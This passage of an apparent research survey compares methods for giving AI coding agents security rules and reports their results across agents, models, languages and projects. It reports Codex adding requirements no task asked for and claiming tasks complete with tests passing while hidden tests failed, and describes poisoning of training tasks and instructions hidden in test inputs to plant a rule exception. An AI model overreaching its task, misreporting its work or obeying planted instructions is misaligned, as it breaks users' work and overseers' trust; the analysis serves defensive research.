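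Performance was also lower outside the training set. Over the main runs, J rose from 55–58% to 74–81% on the training tasks, and from 39–43% to 54–58% on the validation tasks. The later steps still helped on unfamiliar code. For Codex, a library from midway through the run reached a J of 42.9% on the test tasks, compared with 50.6% for the final library.

### The comparison with ACE, SkillOpt and RuleEvolve

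ACE, from *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), builds a collection of advice in a cycle that *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) summarises as generation, reflection and curation. In the comparison, ACE raised the share of working code that was secure for every agent, but P fell by 4 to 7 points and J didn't improve.

*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) treats a single skill document as something to train. A second model reads successful and failed attempts and proposes a limited number of edits, and SkillOpt keeps the edited document only if it scores higher on separate tasks. Like PRECEPT, SkillOpt stores rejected edits, but it uses them as warnings of what to avoid. Trying again after a rejection can still be worthwhile, since the exception for HTML lists failed twice before it passed.

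Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents*, describe RuleEvolve, which keeps a pool of rules files, has a model write variants of them and retains the best. It scores a rules file as

S = −(length of the generated code) − λ · (loss of working code)

where λ sets how heavily lost functionality counts. On one benchmark of programming tasks, RuleEvolve cut the length of the code by more than 60% without lowering the pass rate. For security this would be a poor target, because a bounds check or a list of permitted addresses makes a program longer and the functional tests pass without it. Guo and colleagues therefore gave all three methods J as their goal.

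The goals were then equal, but other conditions still favoured PRECEPT. It learned from full runs of each coding agent, while the other three methods learned from single model calls. SkillOpt normally uses a separate frontier model to write its edits, and Yang and colleagues report that this setup raised GPT-5.5's scores by an average of 23.5 points on six benchmarks unrelated to security. In this comparison, it had to use Qwen3.6 instead. ACE and SkillOpt also started from an empty document, while RuleEvolve began with the published principles. RuleEvolve's code isn't public, so Guo and colleagues wrote their own version. The comparison shows that changing the goal of an existing method doesn't automatically produce PRECEPT's results, but it can't show how the methods would rank with equal resources.

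Guo and colleagues also removed parts of PRECEPT one at a time, in runs of 20 steps with Qwen Code.

| Version | P (%) | J (%) | J/P (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PRECEPT | 47.4 | 45.7 | 96.4 |
| Without moving or regrouping documents | 47.6 | 44.5 | 93.5 |
| Without the acceptance test | 48.1 | 43.3 | 90.0 |
| Without the analysis of causes | 46.0 | 41.9 | 91.2 |
| Without the ledger | 45.9 | 40.7 | 88.8 |
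| Without the records of each run | 46.5 | 39.7 | 85.3 |
| Published principles only | 47.6 | 40.7 | 85.5 |

Each row is one run, and Guo and colleagues warn that differences of a few points could be chance. The clearest result, at the bottom of the table, is that 20 steps of revision did no better than the published principles when there were no records of what the agent had read, changed and failed. More surprisingly, P didn't fall without the acceptance test, although that run kept 19 versions of the library instead of seven. In this run at least, the test helped security more than it helped the code work.

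### Recurrence with the revised library

Guo and colleagues then repeated the 14 sequences with PRECEPT's final libraries. When the agents received the library only for the later tasks, the same type of weakness appeared in 11.5% of runs, compared with 26.7% after the repair alone and 15.0% with the agents' own notes.

The library came from other tasks with the same CWE types, not from the repair in the sequence, so it would have helped just as much if the agent had never made that repair. The 11.5% therefore shows that the lessons apply to new problems and carry over from one session to the next. It doesn't show an agent learning from its own earlier mistake, as the word "recurrence" might suggest.

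In ordinary use, the agent would have the library from the start. In that version of the experiment, 20 of the 42 combinations of agent and sequence produced working, secure code on the first task in all five runs, leaving nothing to repair. In 17 others, the agent still wrote the flaw and repaired it, and the results could be compared with the earlier study. In those 17, the flaw came back in 24.5% of runs, compared with 32.0% without the library. A smaller benefit is expected in these cases because the library had already failed to prevent the flaw once.

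The notes required only one extra request after each repair and came within 3.5 points of the library, mainly by helping with variants of the same problem. PRECEPT needed between 35,600 and 46,400 agent runs to build each library, which comes to at least 11 billion input tokens. Using the library also roughly doubled the text an agent read per task. Other agents can share a library, which spreads out the compute needed to build it, but a small team could reasonably start with notes and rewrite them by hand to cover a class of code.

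### How a harmful rule passed the checks

The template rule that turned `{{name}}` into `{Alice}` also came from this loop, and it passed every check. The tasks it broke were about command injection.

The acceptance test missed the damage because it measures the overall rate across all the training tasks. Only 21 of the 507 tasks involved command injection. If the rate on those 21 had fallen by 23 points, as it did on the test tasks, the overall rate would have dropped by about one point, which is well within the three-point tolerance and hard to tell from chance. The loop also handles the failures that affect the most tasks first, so a problem confined to 21 tasks could go unaddressed for a long time.

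The data needed to catch this rule already existed. Guo and colleagues suggest comparing the runs that opened each rule with the runs that didn't, and the runs that opened this one failed their functional tests more than twice as often. A separate floor for each CWE type would be another safeguard, but with at most 40 training tasks per type, it would need many more runs to separate real losses from noise.

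### SecureForge: searching for prompts that fail

PRECEPT needs a benchmark with security tests before it can start. Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SecureForge*, replace those tests with Semgrep, which lets them generate the tasks automatically. Their method revises a model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a user's request, in three stages:

1. **Find failures.** A model turns examples from the CWE catalogue into ordinary coding requests and removes any mention of a vulnerability. The model under test answers each request several times, and SecureForge keeps the requests that lead to code with a Semgrep alert.
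2. **Multiply them.** A model rewords each request again and again, always starting from the latest accepted version. SecureForge accepts or rejects each rewording according to how often it leads to an alert.
3. **Revise the prompt.** A prompt optimizer called GEPA shows a model the flagged code, the CWE type and the line numbers. The model proposes new system prompts, and GEPA continues from the best.

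The second stage uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard sampling method. It always accepts a reworded request that leads to flagged code at least as often as the current one. If the current request leads to flagged code 40% of the time and the new one 20%, it accepts the new one with probability 20/40, or one half. The search therefore stays near requests that lead to flagged code but can move away from the original wording. It found up to twice as many of these requests as simply rewording the original.

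Before the prompts were revised, frontier models told to write secure production code and given information about the relevant weaknesses still produced flagged code 23% of the time. The revised prompts reduced that rate by up to 48%, while the share of programs that passed their unit tests stayed about the same. Einstein and colleagues also tried the prompts on 203 Python requests that developers had made to coding agents in real projects, and the share of programs that passed their tests and raised no alert increased by up to 13.5%.

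SecureForge covers widely used models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whereas PRECEPT's main results come from one smaller open model. SecureForge is also far cheaper. Einstein and colleagues report a cost of about $150 per model, although the 50 million tokens and the price they give would come to $750.

It is harder to say how much safer the code became. Semgrep both supplied the reward and measured the result, so some of the 48% may be code that no longer triggers an alert but still has the weakness. In the experiment by Lunghi and colleagues, methods guided by an analyzer cut alerts in all 12 comparisons but raised J in only two. Einstein and colleagues didn't run attacks or have experts check the programs.

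The reward also doesn't measure whether the code works, so an empty file would get full marks. Only the unit tests protect against this, and a model wrote them. They don't cover security. The coding model could also see them while it worked, so passing them is a weaker result than passing hidden tests.

As described, the main result compares the rate from the search for failing requests with the rate on new requests after the revision. If the first rate includes the runs used to select the failing requests, part of the fall would have happened with any prompt. This selection effect is also why PRECEPT repeats its runs.

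The revised prompts helped with all CWE types except code injection and missing authentication. For code injection, Einstein and colleagues suspect that the optimizer concentrated on passing the tests. For missing authentication, they point out that a login needs design decisions that a single file may not capture, and analyzers are also weak at finding such flaws.

A revised prompt can also reduce the number of retries needed after a security scan. In one trial, Einstein and colleagues returned Semgrep's alerts to the model and let it try again, up to 36 times. A few retries with the revised prompt left fewer flagged programs than 30 retries with the ordinary prompts. Even a team that scans all its code may therefore benefit from a prompt that prevents alerts.

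### The tests that learning depends on

An agent that learns from its failures needs a correct definition of failure, so PRECEPT assumes that every training task has trustworthy functional and security tests. SeCodePLT shows how much work such tests take. For each Python problem, people wrote the task, a vulnerable solution, a secure solution and both kinds of test. A model then produced variants, and SeCodePLT ran both solutions to confirm that each worked and that only the secure one withstood the attacks.

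The Python tests execute about 91% of the code's lines, but that doesn't mean they cover 91% of possible attacks. Tests could run every line of a redirect function without trying `//evil.com`. SeCodePLT acknowledges that passing all the tests doesn't guarantee a correct program. Guo and colleagues accept that a library could be fitted to the tests without making code secure in general, which is partly why they tried the libraries on a second benchmark.

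The number of training tasks also matters. PRECEPT had 20 to 40 for each CWE type. Guo and colleagues expect companies to accumulate such tasks naturally, since a security fix often comes with a test that reproduces the attack. But a single team might take years to collect 20 tasks about open redirects, so it would probably have to use other people's.

An attacker could exploit that by contributing tasks whose tests reward insecure code. Fresh runs would offer no protection, because the harmful rule really would score better. Guo and colleagues suggest accepting a rule only if it helps on tasks from several contributors, though this would slow learning where only one group of tasks needs the rule.

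A subtler attack would hide instructions in a test's input, which the analysing model reads. The model might then add an exception to an otherwise useful rule, for instance allowing redirects to one particular domain. No test uses that domain, so the comparison would show only the rule's benefits. As a defence, Guo and colleagues propose requiring every exception to cite a functional test that failed without it. They haven't tested either defence. Until somebody does, a person should read each new exception before the agents follow it.

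## Whether the same rules work with other agents and models

A team that has refined its security rules for Codex may later switch to Claude Code, or keep Codex and change the model it runs on. The rules will still work only if the agent loads them and the model follows them. They also help only if the model would otherwise make the mistakes they address. A rule requiring parameterized queries, for example, adds nothing if the model always writes them anyway.

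Whether an agent loads a rules file depends mostly on the file's name. A file called AGENTS.md may have no effect in a tool that looks for CLAUDE.md, and the developer may see no sign of the problem. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, avoided this by saving identical copies of one file under four names. Confirming that the agents had read it was harder. Claude Code's records show it opening the file in 23 of 60 steps, but these were repeat reads, because Claude Code also loads the file without recording it. The program that analysed Codex's records marked the file as read even in runs without one. A simpler check might be to add a harmless instruction with a visible effect, such as a fixed phrase at the end of every reply, and see whether the agent follows it.

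### Exchanging rules between scaffolds

PRECEPT revises a rule library based on an agent's own failures. Guo and colleagues used it to build separate libraries for Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code. They then ran each agent with the other two agents' libraries on the same 129 test tasks, which directly tests what happens when only the scaffold changes. Each cell in the table gives P, the rate of working code, followed by the share of that code that is secure.

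| Agent | No library (%) | Codex's library (%) | Claude Code's library (%) | Qwen Code's library (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 51.3 / 81.3 | 51.4 / 98.5 | 49.5 / 96.9 | 50.1 / 98.1 |
| Claude Code | 46.3 / 79.7 | 46.8 / 98.0 | 49.8 / 97.1 | 48.7 / 98.2 |
| Qwen Code | 45.0 / 81.9 | 48.0 / 97.9 | 51.2 / 96.5 | 48.9 / 97.8 |

With another agent's library, 96.5% to 98.2% of the working code was secure, about as much as with the agent's own. P never fell by more than two points. Multiplying the two figures in each cell gives J, the rate of code that both works and is secure. Using another agent's library raised J by about 6 to 12 points over no library, compared with 9 to 12 points for the agent's own. Qwen Code did slightly better with Claude Code's library than with its own, but the difference could be due to chance.

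The libraries came from three separate runs of PRECEPT, so the similar results also make it less likely that one lucky run produced the gains. But all three agents ran the same model, Qwen3.6. Without a library, their secure shares were within about two points of each other, which suggests that they had similar weaknesses. The libraries also shared the same starting principles and training tasks, and Codex with Qwen3.6 drafted the rules for all three.

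Guo and colleagues also instructed the agent in every task prompt to read the relevant documents. Their results therefore show that the rules still work in another scaffold when the model stays the same and the agent is instructed to read them.

### How scaffolds differ in the weaknesses they produce

On larger tasks, the scaffold may influence which mistakes an agent makes. SecureVibeBench, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, has 105 tasks based on changes to C and C++ projects in which a human developer introduced a memory-safety flaw. In each task, the agent starts from the version of the project just before the flaw and must make the change the developer was making. The benchmark runs a program that triggers the original flaw to check whether the agent has repeated it, and uses Semgrep to scan the code for new ones.

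Chen and colleagues ran three scaffolds (SWE-agent, OpenHands and Aider) with the same five models from 2025. Averaged over the models, J was 14.3% with SWE-agent, 13.9% with OpenHands and 6.7% with Aider. Part of Aider's deficit came from how it loaded files, which a security rule could not have fixed. In one task, Aider with Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to load 13 files at once, exceeded the model's context limit and produced no code. With SWE-agent and OpenHands, which loaded the files gradually, the same model wrote code that worked and was secure.

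SWE-agent and OpenHands had almost the same J but tended to produce different flaws. SWE-agent wrote more vulnerable code on tasks about CWE-475, where a program calls a library function with input for which the function's behaviour is undefined. OpenHands did worse on CWE-122, where a program writes past the end of a block of memory reserved while running. If such differences are real, a library of rules revised from one agent's failures could neglect the flaws that another agent produces most often.

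Some of the differences between scaffolds may be due to chance. CWE-122 accounts for nearly half of the tasks, but most other weakness types have only a few, and Chen and colleagues report no statistical test of the differences.

The benchmark also shows that a scaffold can be good at getting features to work without being as good for security. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote working code on 48.6% of the tasks, and Codex with GPT-5 did so on 46.7%. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote working code on 46.7%, but it had the highest J of all, 23.8%.

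### Exchanging rules between models

To see whether a library also helps another model, Guo and colleagues ran PRECEPT with Mistral Medium 3.5, also open, in the Qwen Code scaffold. They limited the run to 17 steps and compared its library with the one from Qwen3.6's run at the same step. In the table, J is again the product of the two published figures.

| Model writing the code | Guidance | P (%) | J (%) | J/P (%) |
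|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | None | 45.0 | 36.9 | 81.9 |
| Qwen3.6 | Published principles | 47.6 | 40.7 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3.6 | Library learned with Qwen3.6 | 47.4 | 45.7 | 96.4 |
| Qwen3.6 | Library learned with Mistral | 46.0 | 39.8 | 86.5 |
| Mistral | None | 53.2 | 43.6 | 81.9 |
| Mistral | Published principles | 55.0 | 47.2 | 85.8 |
| Mistral | Library learned with Qwen3.6 | 51.0 | 49.6 | 97.3 |
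| Mistral | Library learned with Mistral | 52.9 | 48.2 | 91.2 |

Qwen3.6's library raised the share of Mistral's working code that was secure from 81.9% to 97.3%, a larger gain than Mistral's own library produced. Mistral's library was of little benefit to Qwen3.6, which reached 86.5% with it and 85.5% with the published principles alone.

The secure share overstates the benefit of the successful transfer, because Mistral also wrote less working code with Qwen3.6's library. Mistral's J was about six points higher with that library than with no guidance, but only two or three points higher than with the published principles, which required no learning. For Qwen3.6, Mistral's library produced a slightly lower J than the principles did, though differences this small could be due to chance.

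Mistral did better with Qwen3.6's library than with its own, although one would expect a library to suit the model whose failures shaped it. Mistral had enough failures to learn from. Without guidance, about 10% of its outputs worked but were insecure, compared with about 8% for Qwen3.6. It may have been worse at turning failures into rules, since PRECEPT has the coding agent's own model write them. The result may also be due to chance, since there was only one run per model. Having one model write rules from the other's failures would help separate these explanations, but Guo and colleagues did not try this.

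A team therefore may not need to build a new library for every model, but it can't assume that a library will work with other models just because it worked with the one that produced it.

### The same skills with four models

*How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* (Xue, Akbarpour and colleagues, October 2026) compared more models, but it tested skills that guide an agent in finding vulnerabilities in existing code, not in avoiding them when it writes code. An agent might overlook a flaw in somebody else's code and still avoid it in its own, or recognise a flaw that it often writes. The results still show how much the effect of the same written instructions can depend on the model.

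Xue and colleagues selected 37 of 12,402 public skills to represent different ways of searching. They ran each one in Claude Code with four models on 100 known vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. They told the agent which files to inspect. A run counted as fully correct only if the agent identified the vulnerable function, the responsible statement and the type of weakness.

Of the 14,800 runs, 11.1% were fully correct. The rate ranged from 3% to 15.75% across skills and from 5.5% to 20.2% across models. Among the ten types of weakness, the agents did best on writes (39.5%) and reads (29.2%) outside a block of memory, where the evidence is often close together in the code. They scored below 5% on six types, including errors in locking and in releasing memory.

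Every run used a skill, so the study can't show how much the skills helped. A model with a higher score may have followed the instructions better, or it may have been better at finding vulnerabilities even without them.

Comparing the same skills before and after revision gives clearer evidence. Using a fifth model, GPT-5.6 Luna, Xue and colleagues repeatedly revised five of the best skills based on the skills' failures on the original 100 vulnerabilities. They then tested both versions of each skill with the original four models on 100 new kernel vulnerabilities.

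| Model in Claude Code | Fully correct with the original five skills (%) | Fully correct with the revised skills (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.6 | 18.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.0 | 13.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| All four | 6.05 | 11.20 |

The revisions helped on vulnerabilities that weren't used to write them, and with models other than the one used for the revision, but the benefit was uneven. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained only one percentage point (five more correct runs out of 500). DeepSeek-V3.2 started almost as low and doubled its rate of correct runs, so a weak starting score doesn't explain Haiku's small gain.

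The differences are larger for individual skills. Revising plugin-security-audit raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's correct results from 2 in 100 to 16 but lowered Haiku's from 5 to 4. Revising mcouthon-security-review raised Sonnet 5's from 5 to 17 and left DeepSeek-V4-Pro's at 12. Of the 20 combinations of skill and model, 15 improved and two stayed the same. The other three got worse by only one or two cases each, which could easily be chance.

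Xue and colleagues also analysed why runs failed on the new vulnerabilities. They attributed 8.7% of the failures to gaps in the original skills and almost none to gaps in the revised ones. Yet 1,776 of 2,000 runs with the revised skills still failed, mostly because the agent didn't examine relevant code it could access or drew a conclusion the evidence didn't support. The exact shares are uncertain because a language model assigned these causes, and human reviewers confirmed only about 80% of its labels in an earlier sample. Still, the results suggest that better instructions help only as far as the model can carry them out. In the experiment by Lunghi and colleagues, guidance from a static analyzer similarly helped only one of three models.

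### One rules file in four agents

The studies by Guo, Chen and Xue mostly changed either the scaffold or the model. A company that switches coding tools often changes both. Dhuri also changed both in an October 2026 experiment, which used one 278-word rules file with four agents: Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. Among other things, the file required parameterized queries, salted password hashes and a list of permitted redirect targets.

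The agents worked on small Python web applications for payments, insurance claims, scheduling and access control. Each project had a three-step task and hidden tests that the agent could not see. Dhuri ran every agent with no rules file, with the security rules, and with a neutral file of about the same length that contained no rule an agent could break. The table gives the average share of hidden tests that the finished projects passed.

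| Agent | Projects | No file (%) | Security rules (%) | Neutral file (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 20 | 98.5 | 97.2 | 95.0 |
| Codex | 12 | 99.0 | 67.7 | 100.0 |
| Gemini CLI | 12 | 96.0 | 97.8 | 96.4 |
| OpenCode | 12 | 99.1 | 96.7 | 97.9 |

Codex's score fell by about a third with the security rules, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex passed every hidden test with the neutral file, so having an extra file to read did not cause the drop.

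The loss came from a conflict between two rules, which Dhuri had not planned. The first covered requests that a client may send twice, for instance because the connection failed before the reply arrived. The client attaches a unique value called an idempotency key, and the server ignores any repeat with the same key, so the customer isn't charged twice. The file required this key for "any handler that can be retried" and gave webhooks (automatic messages between services) and payment calls as examples. The second rule required the agent to implement exactly what each task specified.

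Almost any request can be retried, and the file also told agents to choose the strictest reading of an ambiguous requirement. In six of its 12 projects, Codex required an idempotency key on routes where the task hadn't mentioned one. In one project, the task was to let users create API keys, which programs use to identify themselves to a service. Codex made the server reject any request to create an API key without an idempotency key. The hidden tests followed the task and never sent an idempotency key, so only one of the three tests passed.

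This is the same kind of mistake as the filter that locks out O'Brien. Codex's own tests didn't reveal it because Codex had written them for the stricter requirement. In 11 of 36 steps with the security rules, Codex reported that the task was complete and the tests had passed, but the code failed more than half of the hidden tests. Those 11 steps come from only four projects, because later steps built on the code from earlier ones.

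Dhuri accepts that the text of the file supports Codex's reading, but the hidden tests reflect Dhuri's own reading, so the rule is partly at fault. In the form that Guo and colleagues use, the rule would specify when it applies (the task or the project's documentation defines an idempotency key for this route) and what must stay allowed (requests to other routes work without one). That would probably have removed the conflict, though nobody has tested it.

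Each agent ran a different model, so the experiment can't show whether the scaffold or the model led Codex to read the rule so strictly. In the exchange of PRECEPT's libraries, Codex with Qwen3.6 lost little or no working code. That might mean the model was responsible, but PRECEPT had also checked its rules against functional tests, whereas Dhuri's file had no such check. Each agent attempted each project only once under each condition, so the experiment also can't show how often Codex would repeat that choice.

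Dhuri could not measure any security benefit from the file. Automatic checks for eight kinds of bug raised 31 alerts on the finished projects, and Dhuri read each flagged line without knowing which condition it came from. All 31 were false alarms. Some concerned database queries that inserted a fixed list of column names but passed every outside value as a parameter. Even without the file, the agents made none of the mistakes the checks could detect, so the file could not reduce them.

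Before this review, the rules had seemed to help, since there were 11 alerts without the rules file and six with it. A study that relied on alerts could have reported that the file reduced bugs by nearly half.

These agents may still need security rules even though the experiment found no real bugs, because the main application file in each project had at most 123 lines, and agents generally write much safer code on small tasks than in large projects. Dhuri also wrote the rules, the projects and the hidden tests and did all the scoring alone, though the design and the analysis code were public before the experiment began. The results still show that a rules file can be harmless with three agents and break half of a fourth agent's projects. A team that changes its agent or model should therefore rerun its functional tests with the rules in place, using tests that the agent didn't write.

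## Whether rules work in other languages and in whole projects

A team that keeps the same agent and model may still need to apply rules refined on short Python functions to a C program, or to a new feature in a project with hundreds of files. Guo and colleagues tested both cases using the rule libraries that PRECEPT had built from agents' failures.

### From Python to four other languages

To test the rules in other languages, Guo and colleagues took Qwen Code's rule library, which was learned from the Python functions in SeCodePLT, and used it on 46 tasks from CWEval. The tasks in both benchmarks are short, but different people wrote each set, so rules that only describe SeCodePLT's preferred output format should not help on CWEval.

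On CWEval's ten Python tasks, the share of working code that was secure rose from 70.2% without guidance to 88.6% with the library. The share of runs that produced working code rose slightly, from 84.0% to 87.9%.

The results in other languages varied widely. The next table compares the library with published principles that Guo and colleagues collected for CWEval, including guides to each language. J is again the product of the two published figures.

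| Language | Tasks | Published principles, P / J / secure share (%) | Library learned from Python, P / J / secure share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 10 | 79.0 / 71.0 / 89.9 | 87.9 / 77.9 / 88.6 |
| Go | 7 | 81.4 / 75.7 / 93.0 | 95.0 / 86.6 / 91.2 |
| JavaScript | 9 | 74.4 / 63.3 / 85.1 | 60.0 / 46.7 / 77.8 |
| C++ | 8 | 81.2 / 72.4 / 89.2 | 70.0 / 60.0 / 85.7 |
| C | 12 | 79.2 / 68.3 / 86.3 | 70.0 / 50.8 / 72.6 |
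| All | 46 | 78.9 / 69.7 / 88.4 | 75.3 / 62.4 / 82.9 |

The secure share is a poor guide here because it counts only working code, as the JavaScript results show. Without guidance, Qwen Code wrote working code in 86.7% of runs, and 60.3% of that code was secure, so about 52% of runs produced code that was both working and secure (J). The library raised the secure share to 77.8%, but so many programs stopped working that J fell to 47%. The published principles that PRECEPT started from raised J to 63%, so they would have served a JavaScript developer better than the library.

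Across the five languages, every set of rules, including the published principles, increased the share of working code that was secure. However, every set also reduced the share of code that worked by more than the three points PRECEPT allows. The library learned from Python reduced it by more than six points overall.

Guo and colleagues conclude that a library helps only in the language it was learned from, but their results for Go are an exception. Without guidance, Qwen Code's Go programs worked in 81.4% of runs, and 64.9% of the working ones were secure. Both figures rose sharply with PRECEPT's library, which was learned without any Go tasks. The seven Go tasks are too few to show that the library suits Go in general, but they suggest that a team can't predict from the language alone whether rules learned from another language will help.

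Guo and colleagues don't trace what went wrong in C, C++ and JavaScript. Wording that only makes sense in Python is a more likely cause than the change of benchmark, which can't be the whole explanation because the Python programs kept working. For example, a rule to raise an exception for oversized input has no direct equivalent in C, where functions usually report errors through their return value. PRECEPT did send back some drafts for containing details of one language, but it could test the rest only on Python tasks.

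The languages also differ in their typical weaknesses. None of the 17 CWE types in SeCodePLT is a memory error such as writing past the end of an array, so the library was built without examples of the best-known danger in C. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark of real vulnerabilities, agents secured 30% of the C tasks but only 10% of the PHP tasks, and much of the difference came from the types of weakness involved. The C tasks were almost all about memory safety, where agents do best, whereas the PHP tasks mostly involved injection, access control and file handling.

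Training in all five languages didn't solve the problem. Guo and colleagues built another library from 73 CWEval tasks, and it did little better than the published principles on either benchmark. On SeCodePLT's test tasks, J rose only from 40.4% to 42.0%. The 73 tasks covered 18 types of weakness, about four per type, compared with 20 to 40 in SeCodePLT. Most were also the same problems repeated in five languages, which gives an agent practice in syntax but few new situations to learn from.

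CWEval's split was also harder, because none of the weakness types in its test tasks appeared in training. A lesson about redirects can't be expected to help with weak encryption. The weak result is therefore better evidence of how many failures, and how varied, PRECEPT needs than of how well it learns in several languages.

### The trial on real Python projects

For whole projects, Guo and colleagues used 184 tasks from 101 projects in SusVibes, which asks agents to add features that human programmers had once written insecurely. They used 88 tasks for training, 48 for validation and 48 for the final test, and kept all tasks from the same project in one group. PRECEPT then built a library over 20 steps with Codex and Qwen3.6. Codex attempted each test task three times with each kind of guidance.

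| Guidance | P (%) | J (%) | Secure share of working code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4 | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Published principles | 52.8 | 5.6 | 10.5 |
| Library learned on SeCodePLT | 52.1 | 6.9 | 13.3 |
| Library learned on SusVibes | 53.5 | 6.9 | 13.0 |

No library made a significant difference. Under each condition, about half of the attempts worked, and roughly seven in eight of the working programs were vulnerable. With 144 attempts per row, a J of 6.9% means ten successes, and the published principles had eight. The successes came from tasks that Codex also solved securely under the other conditions, so the libraries didn't help it solve any additional tasks securely.

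The trial rules out a large benefit for this agent and model, but it could not have detected a small one. If the library had repeated the gain of about nine points it showed on the short functions, Codex would have had about 23 successes instead of ten, which would probably have stood out. Two or three extra successes would have been indistinguishable from chance.

Guo and colleagues looked for causes in the training run records and in 30 test tasks where Codex had the SusVibes library but still wrote code that worked and was vulnerable. They point to missing knowledge of the project, lessons that concern only one task, and guidance that is far away when the agent edits the code.

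### Security that depends on the project

In the Jinja case, CVE-2024-22195, the function Codex wrote neutralised special characters in HTML attribute values but did not check the attribute names.

Suppose a website lets users add attributes to a paragraph, provided that their names begin with `data-`, a prefix for harmless labels. An attacker submits the name `data-note onclick` with the value `steal()`. The website accepts the name because of its prefix, and the function writes:

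```html
<p data-note onclick="steal()">
```

A space ends an attribute name in HTML, so the browser reads two attributes. The second runs the attacker's script when someone clicks the paragraph. Escaping the value doesn't prevent this, because `steal()` contains no characters that are special in HTML.

The check has to refuse attribute names that contain a space and accept ordinary ones such as `data-note`. A rule that allowed only letters would reject `data-note` because of its hyphen. The agent also can't forbid outside code from choosing attribute names, since writing those names is the function's job.

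That check could be written as a general rule for any program that produces HTML, so the Jinja case is partly a gap in the published advice. Other tasks depend more clearly on the project. No general rule can specify who may publish a page in Wagtail, or which whole numbers are valid in Vyper, a language for blockchain programs. Guo and colleagues counted about half of the 30 tasks as this kind.

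Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *A.S.E 2.0* that the share may be even higher elsewhere. They built a benchmark of 145 tasks in seven languages from real vulnerabilities in 51 projects, and two experts independently judged what a secure solution to each task needed. Standard features of the language were enough for 41 tasks. Another 67 needed one of the project's own functions, and 37 depended on a rule specific to the project. Nearly all the access-control tasks were in the last group. The researchers chose vulnerabilities they could reproduce, so these shares don't describe software in general.

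### Lessons that concern a single task

PRECEPT learns by finding failures with a common cause, but it rarely found any in real projects. On SusVibes, 98% of its security findings applied to only one task each, compared with 70% on SeCodePLT. A new rule that fixes one of 88 training tasks raises J by about one point at most, which is too little to distinguish from normal variation between runs.

The course of the run supports this. PRECEPT accepted four libraries in 20 steps. Their J on the training tasks was between 10.3% and 11.9% at acceptance, against 10.3% for the published principles. It fell to between 7.6% and 10.2% when PRECEPT measured them again in later rounds, so the apparent progress was probably luck.

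The trial also didn't test whether an agent benefits from lessons about the project it is working on. Each project's tasks stayed in one group, so PRECEPT couldn't learn Wagtail's permission rules in training and then apply them in the test. The results show only that lessons from some projects didn't help with others.

### Rules read long before the edit

Agents made a median of nine tool calls, such as opening a file or running a command, per SeCodePLT task and 108 per SusVibes task. The library made up 5.6% of the model's input text on the short SeCodePLT tasks, but only 0.11% on SusVibes, where agents worked in whole projects.

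Codex had instructions to open the relevant documents before writing any code. It opened none on ten of the 30 failed tasks. On 16 others it read at least one document but never returned to the library after its first edit, and it looked again on only four. It therefore wrote most of its code long after reading its last rule.

That makes it plausible that the rules had lost their influence by then, but doesn't prove it. All 30 tasks were failures, and there were too few successes to show whether agents that reread the rules did better. For tasks that depend on a project's own policy, rereading a general rule would not have supplied the missing fact.

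### Proposed remedies

Guo and colleagues propose a remedy for each cause and have tested none of them so far.

To supply the missing knowledge, they would start a separate library for each project. They would look for functions that the project's security tests exercise or that earlier security fixes changed, such as validators and permission checks. Each function would become a rule that names the code that must use it. OpenEMR, a system for medical records, offers an example, since Yu and colleagues mention its permission check for amendments to a patient's record. A rule for it might read:

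- Situation: the code accepts or changes an amendment to a patient's record.
- Check: it first calls `aclCheckCore` for the permission on patient amendments.
- Allowed: staff who have that permission can still make the change.

Few projects are likely to write down security facts about their own code today, since their rules files rarely mention security. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* found some that do, with instructions such as "Use Laravel's prepared statements to prevent SQL injection". That is sound advice for any program built with the Laravel framework, but it isn't specific to one project. Developers would have less to write if rules were drawn from past fixes, although a young project may not have any.

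Guo and colleagues suggest replaying a project's history, so that the agent learns from earlier tasks and then faces later ones in the same code, where the same validator or permission might matter again. SusVibes has too few tasks per project for this, with fewer than two on average.

They would also put the relevant rules back into the agent's context at every edit. If the code became more secure, that would confirm that distance was the problem. If it didn't, the missing project knowledge would be the more likely cause. Claude Code's file-specific rules work similarly, but they load when the agent reads a matching file, which may be long before it makes the change.

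Warning a model at the right time may not be enough. Lunghi and colleagues warned models as soon as they wrote a flagged line, but only one of the three models benefited. The FALCON system, by contrast, shows an agent a successful attack when it tries to submit its work, and this improved security on SusVibes by three to five points. The evidence arrives after the edit, but it concerns the agent's own code, so the agent doesn't have to judge whether a general rule applies.

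### Showing the model a project's safeguards

Nobody seems to have tested the full set of remedies, but Yu and colleagues tested the idea behind the project library. They removed a piece of code from each project and asked a model to rewrite it from a description that mentioned no attack or defence. The model also saw the rest of the file and a selection of other code from the project, and only that selection changed between conditions. A program built the result, ran functional tests and carried out the original attack. The researchers compared 19 conditions with six models and three attempts at each rewrite, for 49,590 programs in total.

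One task involved the GIF reader in libjpeg-turbo, an image library. A zero-width image makes the vulnerable version divide by zero. The task description didn't mention such images, but the project's code for other formats already rejected them. With four different selections of project code that left out those checks, GPT-5.4 always wrote code that passed the functional tests but was vulnerable to the attack. When a selection included the check from the Targa reader, the model copied it, and the attack failed every time.

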